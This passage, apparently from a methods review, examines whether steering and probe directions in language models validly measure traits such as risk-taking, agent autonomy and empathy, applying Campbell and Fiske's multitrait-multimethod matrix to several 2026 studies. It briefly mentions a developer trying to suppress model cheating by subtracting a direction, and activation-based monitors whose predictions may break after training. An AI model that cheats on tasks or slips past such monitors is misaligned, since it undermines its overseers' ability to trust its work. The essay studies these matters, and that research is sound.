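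Repeating the steering on decisions where the model is nearly undecided would test whether the context is the obstacle. In the personality study, the strongly extraverted character could be replaced with an ambivalent one. Steering with the probe's weights and then with its pattern, at strengths that produce equal side effects, would show whether the steering failed because the weights act as a filter. Both tests take little extra work because they need no new direction.

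### What a failed steering test permits

If steering along a direction does not change behaviour, the direction is not a reliable means of control under the conditions tested. This matters to a developer who hoped to suppress cheating by subtracting a "desperation" direction. The null result also weakens the claim that a score predicts behaviour because the direction drives it, but how much depends on how precise the result is. Walsh and Barkett report no confidence intervals for their steering effects, so it is unclear from their data how large an effect they could have missed. A useful test would rule out even effects that are small compared with the effect of changing the prompt.

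If changing an activation along a direction does not change behaviour, the model may still have the state, the state may still influence behaviour, and the score may still measure it, as with a failed removal. Moving a thermometer's needle does not warm the room, but that does not make the thermometer less valid. An activation is more closely tied to what it measures than a needle is, because later layers can use it, but they may use a different part of the activation from the one the score measures.

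A monitor that only has to predict behaviour can still use a direction that fails to steer it. But if the direction is a by-product of whatever causes the behaviour, further training might break the correlation without changing the behaviour, so the developer needs to check the predictions again after every update.

Naming a measure after an internal state is harder to justify when, in theory, that state affects behaviour. There is good evidence that Walsh and Barkett's score measures whether a text describes an outcome as open or settled. Calling it a measure of the model's attitude to risk would require evidence that the score predicts or changes risky choices, and in their study it did neither.

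## Agreement between measures of one trait and separation of different traits

If a model has an attitude to risk, different measures of that attitude should agree. A model that describes itself as bold should also bet more in a card game, and an internal score for risk-taking should rise with both. The score should correlate less with scores for other traits, such as generosity. Psychologists call these two requirements convergent and discriminant validity. *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) showed how to check them together.

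### A matrix with two traits and two methods

Every test score depends on both a trait and a way of measuring it. A score on a risk-taking questionnaire reflects willingness to take risks, but also habits of answering questionnaires, such as agreeing with most statements. A score from a game in which the model names a number also reflects any preference for large numbers. With only one trait or only one method, nobody can tell these influences apart, so the multitrait-multimethod matrix needs at least two of each.

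In this invented example, a researcher runs a model under many system prompts and measures risk-taking and generosity under each, using a questionnaire and a task for each trait. In the risk-taking task, the model turns over cards that may bring a loss. In the generosity task, it gives away money. The table shows the correlations between the four scores across prompts, with reliabilities in brackets. A score's reliability is how well it agrees with a repeat of the same test.

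| | Risk questionnaire | Generosity questionnaire | Risk task | Generosity task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk questionnaire | (0.80) | | | |
| Generosity questionnaire | 0.60 | (0.80) | | |
| Risk task | 0.20 | 0.00 | (0.80) | |
| Generosity task | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.60 | (0.80) |

Suppose that every score comes from three unrelated sources:

score = √0.2 T + √0.6 M + √0.2 E

T is the trait, M the method and E random error, each with a variance of 1. Sharing a trait adds 0.2 to the correlation between two scores, and sharing a method adds 0.6, which gives all the numbers in the table.

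Risk-taking and generosity are unrelated here, yet their questionnaires correlate at 0.60. Someone who used only questionnaires would probably conclude that risk-taking models are generous. A shared method can also make a single trait look well measured. A second risk questionnaire that triggers the same answering habits would correlate with the first at 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.80, and three quarters of this agreement would come from those habits. The trait itself contributes 0.20, which is the correlation between the questionnaire and the task.

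Campbell and Fiske set four requirements for such a matrix. Measures of the same trait by different methods should correlate substantially. They should correlate more strongly than measures that share neither trait nor method, and more strongly than measures of different traits by the same method. The pattern of correlations among traits should also be the same under every method. The invented scores fail because 0.20 is lower than 0.60.

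Real tests often fail in the same way. In a 1934 study of schoolchildren, classmates' ratings of courtesy and honesty correlated at 0.74, but their ratings of courtesy correlated at only 0.13 with a word-association test of courtesy. A social intelligence test from the same decade gave no evidence of a separate social ability, because its subtests correlated at 0.23 to 0.31 with each other and at 0.29 to 0.40 with subtests of ordinary mental ability that used a different kind of question.

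Campbell and Fiske point out that agreement between measures shows validity only when their methods are very different, and that agreement between nearly identical methods shows reliability. By this standard, the near-perfect match Noël found between directions built with the same wrapper is evidence only of reliability. Activation measures can share much of their method, including the format of the contrast texts, the token position and the judge model.

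### Nine directions for risk-taking

Earlier studies found that models' descriptions of themselves often do not match what they do. But a questionnaire and a game use different prompts, which may put the model in different states. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (Kocielnik, Song and colleagues, 2026) tried to reduce this problem in four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters by adding the same direction to the activations, at a matched strength, in both settings.

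The team measured behaviour with two games that psychologists use. In the Columbia Card Task, the model is told how many of 32 face-down cards bring a loss, along with the possible gain and loss, and gives the number of cards it would turn over. In the Balloon Analogue Risk Task, each pump of a balloon earns money, but the earnings are lost if the balloon bursts. The score in both games is the log-odds that the model chooses more than half of the maximum number of cards or pumps.

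For self-report, the team used a 44-item Big Five questionnaire, which never mentions risk, and DOSPERT, a 30-item questionnaire about risky activities. They combined the Big Five scores according to a profile of human risk-takers, who tend to score high on extraversion and openness and low on the other three traits.

The nine methods used to build directions fall into four families. The table gives the median effect of each family, in standard deviations of the effects of random directions.

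| Source of the direction | Example of the risk-seeking side | Effect on behaviour | Effect on self-report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task instructions (2 methods) | "Take maximum risks. Flip as many cards as possible" | 6.2 | 6.9 on the Big Five, 33.4 on DOSPERT |
| The model's own choices (2 methods) | Game situations in which the model would turn over many cards | 42.1 | 1.8 |
| Descriptions of risk-takers (3 methods) | Someone who seeks thrills and adventure | 0.7 | 6.6 |
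| Big Five profiles (2 methods) | Someone imaginative, outgoing and careless | 0.4 | 8.9 |

An effect counted only if it went in the intended direction and differed from the average random effect by more than 3.5 standard deviations. The team checked this separately for each combination of method, model and test, or "cell". The directions from trait descriptions, including the Big Five profiles, met both criteria in 31 of 40 self-report cells and in none of 40 behavioural cells. Steering a model to describe itself as a risk-taker therefore did not reliably make it take risks. Steering at up to eight times the main strength did not change this.

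By contrast, directions derived from the model's own choices passed in all 16 behavioural cells but had only weak and inconsistent effects on self-report. Task instructions passed in 11 of 16 behavioural cells and 24 of 32 self-report cells, so they seemed to affect both behaviour and self-report.

The table's unit makes the behavioural effect of own choices look bigger than it is, because random directions hardly change the games. In one case, steering towards risk and steering away from it differed by 0.85 in log-odds, enough to raise the chance of turning over more than half the cards from 40% to 61%. This is a clear but not overwhelming change.

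The same direction, built from the card game, changed behaviour in the balloon game by only 0.12. The direction built from the balloon game changed behaviour in that game by 1.63 and in the card game by 0.03. Overall, the own-choice directions kept 7% of their effect when the team applied them to the other game. The two behavioural measures therefore disagree with each other as well as with the questionnaires, and names such as "card-game choices" would fit these directions better than "risk-taking".

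The way the team built the own-choice directions may explain part of this. They sorted game situations by how many cards the model would turn over and contrasted the high group with the low group. A model with a fixed attitude to risk would also turn over more cards when fewer bring losses. The direction may therefore represent good odds, or the size of the intended answer, rather than a willingness to accept bad odds.

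The families also differ in where the team read the activations. They read those for trait descriptions over neutral text, but those for task instructions and the model's own choices at the token where the model decides in the game. A direction read at that token might affect decisions more for that reason alone. Kocielnik and colleagues found a similar ordering of the families when they put the descriptions and instructions into prompts instead of steering, so the reading position is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

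### Shortcuts and shared routes

The instruction to flip as many cards as possible encourages large numbers as well as risk. A direction that represents "large number" would raise the card count without changing the model's attitude to risk. To test for this, the team built twelve directions for surface cues, including quantities, task wording, answer format and agreement with questionnaire items. They then subtracted each steering vector's components along these directions.

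After this correction, task instructions kept 32% of their behavioural effect (95% confidence interval 18% to 47%) and no longer passed the threshold at any strength. Most of the loss came from the quantity cues. Own-choice directions kept 74% of their behavioural effect. On self-report, the three families that had an effect kept 64% to 66% of it.

Taking more risk in the card game means turning over more cards, so quantity may be part of the construct. The correction may therefore have removed some of the intended behaviour along with the shortcut, as the team acknowledges. A game in which the cautious choice is the larger number, such as how much money to keep in reserve, would separate risk-taking from a preference for larger numbers. DOSPERT has a similar weakness because a higher rating means more risk on every item, so a preference for high numbers would raise the score. The Big Five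 questionnaire largely avoids this by scoring 16 of its items in reverse.

The directions that change self-report overlap little with those that change behaviour at the point where the team adds them to the model. When the team removed from each steering vector everything it shared with the vector families for the other output, task-instruction vectors kept 97% of their effect on behaviour and own-choice vectors kept 92%. But two perpendicular vectors can still depend on the same later processing. To test for this, the team removed directions from the model's activations at every layer and token while steering it, a method they call route removal.

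In this test, the researchers removed the other families that affect the same output, one at a time. The "own choices" family then kept only 40% of its effect on behaviour. Descriptions of risk-takers kept 38% of their effect on self-report, and Big Five profiles kept 32%. The families seem to share some of the processing that leads to an answer.

The team then removed the twelve surface directions from the activations while the model answered the questionnaires. This eliminated the effect of steering (a median of −11% remained), whereas removing twelve random directions left 99%. Kocielnik and colleagues caution against concluding that self-report depends on surface cues alone, because the removal also changed the unsteered model's answers. It may therefore have disrupted how the model produces ratings without revealing anything about risk.

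When the team combined a behaviour direction with a self-report direction and reversed one of them, reported and actual risk-taking moved in opposite directions in 69% to 89% of cases, depending on the model.

The study includes only one trait, so it tests agreement much better than separation. It does not show whether the own-choice directions would also change generosity or any other number the model outputs.

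### Five agent traits and one log of tool calls

Yap (2026), in *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors*, tested whether five traits were separate in one Qwen model: autonomy, eagerness to use tools, persistence, risk calibration and deference. Risk calibration here covers trying new approaches, extending the scope of a task and tolerating uncertainty. For each trait, Yap trained a probe on sparse-autoencoder features from prompts written to bring out or suppress that trait, then converted the probe weights into a steering direction.

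The steered model then worked through 50 tasks as an agent that could search the web, run code, read and write files, or ask the user questions. Yap calculated five scores from the log of its tool calls. The table shows how much steering along each direction changed each score, in standard deviations (Cohen's d).

| Score | Autonomy steering | Tool-use steering | Persistence steering | Risk-calibration steering | Deference steering |
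|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 0.94 | 0.68 | 1.29 | 1.29 | 0.52 |
| Tool use | 1.00 | 0.62 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.75 |
| Persistence | 0.37 | 0.08 | −0.52 | −0.49 | 0.19 |
| Risk | 0.94 | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.40 | 0.65 |
| Deference | −0.94 | −0.68 | −1.29 | −1.29 | −0.52 |

No direction had its largest effect on its own trait alone. The persistence and deference directions lowered the scores they were meant to raise. Since all five directions made the model ask the user less often, Yap concluded that they mainly act on a single "agency axis", which runs from deferring to the user to acting independently.

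The scores cannot fully support this conclusion, because they all come from the same log. The autonomy score is 1 if the model never asks the user and 0 otherwise, and the deference score is the reverse, so these two rows contain one result. A model that stops calling tools also counts as autonomous. Yap reports that the persistence and risk-calibration directions mostly suppressed questions to the user without replacing them with other actions, so their autonomy effects of 1.29 may reflect inactivity.

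Yap acknowledges the overlap between autonomy and deference but points out that the tool-use and risk scores come from separate counts and also rose. However, the risk score is not fully independent of the autonomy score, because it is the share of tool calls that run code or write files, and the total includes questions to the user. The evidence for a shared axis is strongest for the autonomy, tool-use and deference directions, which all clearly increased the use of other tools, but they produced different kinds of action. Running code made up 48% of tool calls under autonomy steering at a strength of 2, while web searches made up 88% under tool-use steering at a strength of 3. A second method, such as human ratings of the full transcripts, could show whether the five traits are less alike than they appear in the log.

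The directions themselves were nearly perpendicular, with cosines of at most 0.086, though most came from different layers, which makes a cosine hard to interpret. Directions with little geometric overlap can still change behaviour in similar ways, so a low cosine is weak evidence that two directions measure different traits.

The directions for risk calibration and tool use came from the same layer, and their probes explained almost the same share of variance in the labels of new prompts, 79.5% and 79.2%. Steering for tool use increased actions other than asking the user, while steering for risk calibration only suppressed questions. Yap concludes that the risk-calibration direction predicts cautious or bold behaviour without causing it. However, the probe predicted whether a prompt was written to encourage boldness, not what the model would do. The direction also came from probe weights,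 which can steer badly even when the model uses the concept, and Yap did not compare it with a difference-of-means direction.

### Empathy as several mechanisms

A trait can also have components that do not change together. Ha, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Steerable but Multi-Axial*, studied three components of supportive replies: acknowledging the other person's feelings, interpreting their situation, and asking questions that invite them to say more. A classifier trained on human annotations scored each component from 0 to 2. The team built a difference-of-means direction for each component in three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

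At layer 15, steering along each component's direction raised that component's score in every model. It also changed the scores of the other components. In Llama, for instance, steering towards questions raised the question score by 0.57 and lowered the acknowledgement score by 0.225. The question and interpretation directions had cosines of −0.45 to −0.53, while the question and acknowledgement directions were close to perpendicular, with cosines of 0.08 to 0.13. The three directions should point roughly the same way if the components were interchangeable signs of one empathic state.

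The opposition may come partly from the example replies. If replies that ask questions seldom offer interpretations, the contrast between replies with and without questions would also reflect a difference in interpretation, with the opposite sign. Ha and colleagues also suggest that questions and acknowledgement compete within a reply, because words used for one leave less room for the other. Neither effect would show that the model has three separate empathic processes.

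The component scores are also uncertain. A second judge, GPT-5-mini, applied the same rubric to the same replies. For the unsteered Qwen model, the classifier gave an average interpretation score of 0.16 and GPT-5-mini gave 1.78. After moderate steering, the classifier's score rose by 0.16, while GPT-5-mini's fell by 0.06. The judges agreed more closely on how steering affected acknowledgement and questions, so the finding that steering can change individual components is more secure for those two.

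Ha and colleagues then gave the models short personas, such as "cynical person" or "engineer". Some personas changed the empathy scores considerably, but the three directions together accounted for only about 3% of the squared change in activations. That is still far more than the 0.07% or so that three random directions out of 4,096 would capture. A persona also changes vocabulary, tone and subject matter, so much of the other 97% may have nothing to do with empathy. Even so, the three directions are a poor summary of a persona's overall effect on the model.

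### Are the Big Five directions independent?

Directions for personality traits are easiest to combine if each one changes only its own trait. Suppose the unit directions for extraversion and openness have a cosine of 0.5. Adding 2 units of the extraversion direction then also raises the projection onto the openness direction by 2 × 0.5 = 1, so a model steered to be more outgoing would also score as more open.

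Kocielnik and colleagues built one of their Big Five profiles by adding five trait directions, with minus signs for conscientiousness, agreeableness and neuroticism. The combined family changed self-report, but this does not show that the five directions are independent, because a sum of overlapping directions can also work. Their removal test showed substantial overlap between the broader families. When they removed the components that a vector shared with the other self-report families, descriptions of risk-takers kept only 7% of their effect on self-report, and Big Five profiles kept 33%. Almost all of the risk descriptions' effect therefore depended on components shared with other families, even though the Big Five texts never mention risk.

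This overlap could reflect a real link between personality and reported risk-taking, or it could come from a shared method, since most of the descriptions use a frame such as "Act as if you're someone who" and the team tested the resulting directions on questionnaires. Chen and colleagues also found that shifts along the persona vector for one undesirable trait often predicted the expression of another. The available evidence gives little reason to assume that such directions are independent.

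The Big Five correlate in people, and some analyses find a general factor behind them, so complete independence is the wrong target. By Campbell and Fiske's fourth criterion, the traits should relate to each other in the same way whichever method measures them. Researchers could test this by steering along each of the five directions and measuring all five traits, once with a questionnaire and once with tasks. If extraversion steering raised openness by the same proportion under both methods, the overlap would more likely come from the traits, whereas an increase only on the questionnaire would make the method the more likely source.

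### When two measures fail to agree

Campbell and Fiske list three explanations for disagreement between two measures of one trait: neither method measures the trait, only one of them does, or the trait is not a single thing. In the third case, the problem is with the concept rather than the measures, and the concept may group behaviours that have separate causes in the model.

Random error is the simplest fault in a measure. It weakens a correlation according to

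observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability₁ × reliability₂)

If two measures each have a reliability of 0.50 and the true correlation is 0.60, researchers will observe a correlation of 0.60 × 0.50 = 0.30. More items or repeated measurements should then raise the agreement. Marsh and colleagues describe an extended version of the matrix that uses latent correlations, which estimate how strongly the underlying quantities are related after removing random error. Shared surface cues or a badly built direction need different repairs, but these should also improve agreement between the measures.

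If the concept is the problem, better measures of each behaviour will not bring them together. The following table contrasts the two explanations.

| Test | The measure is bad | The trait is not one thing in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Improve the reliability of both measures and remove surface cues | Agreement rises | Agreement stays low |
| Compare several behavioural tasks with each other | The tasks agree, and the faulty measure stands apart | The tasks disagree too |
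| Build a direction from many tasks and try it on a new one | It changes behaviour in the new task | It works only on tasks like the old ones |
| Group the behaviours under a different concept | Agreement hardly improves | Agreement improves across methods |

Random error is unlikely to explain the poor transfer between the games in the risk-taking study. The team read exact probabilities, so repeating a measurement gives the same result, and both the games and the questionnaires responded strongly to some directions. One weakness is that the permitted answers in the balloon game received only about 4% of the model's probability, but the game responded clearly to directions built from it, so it could register an effect. The poor transfer therefore supports the view that "risk-taking" combines separate things in these models.

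That view still needs testing on many tasks. Each own-choice direction came from one game, so features of that game may have hidden a weaker component that both directions share. Researchers could build a direction from ten games with different layouts, including some in which the cautious answer is the larger number, and try it on an eleventh. If it changed choices there, the earlier directions would have been too narrow, and researchers could keep the concept of risk-taking. If it failed to transfer, separate measures for separate kinds of risky choice would be more useful.

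The agency study suggests that human trait names may be too narrow for language models, and the empathy study suggests that they may be too broad. Measurement problems could explain part of both results, because the agency study scored different traits from the same tool calls and the judges in the empathy study disagreed about the same replies. "Agency" would be a better concept than the five original traits only if a direction for it predicted independent action in new tasks and under a different scoring method.

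Self-report and behaviour can also disagree in people. Kocielnik and colleagues cite a large study of people in which risk questionnaires agreed with each other, but risk tasks correlated only weakly with the questionnaires and with one another. People may therefore have several loosely related tendencies rather than a single disposition towards risk, so a model that fails to show a single disposition may not differ from them in this respect. A developer who wants to know whether a model will make risky trades should test it on trades, because its questionnaire answers and its choices in a card game are not reliable substitutes.
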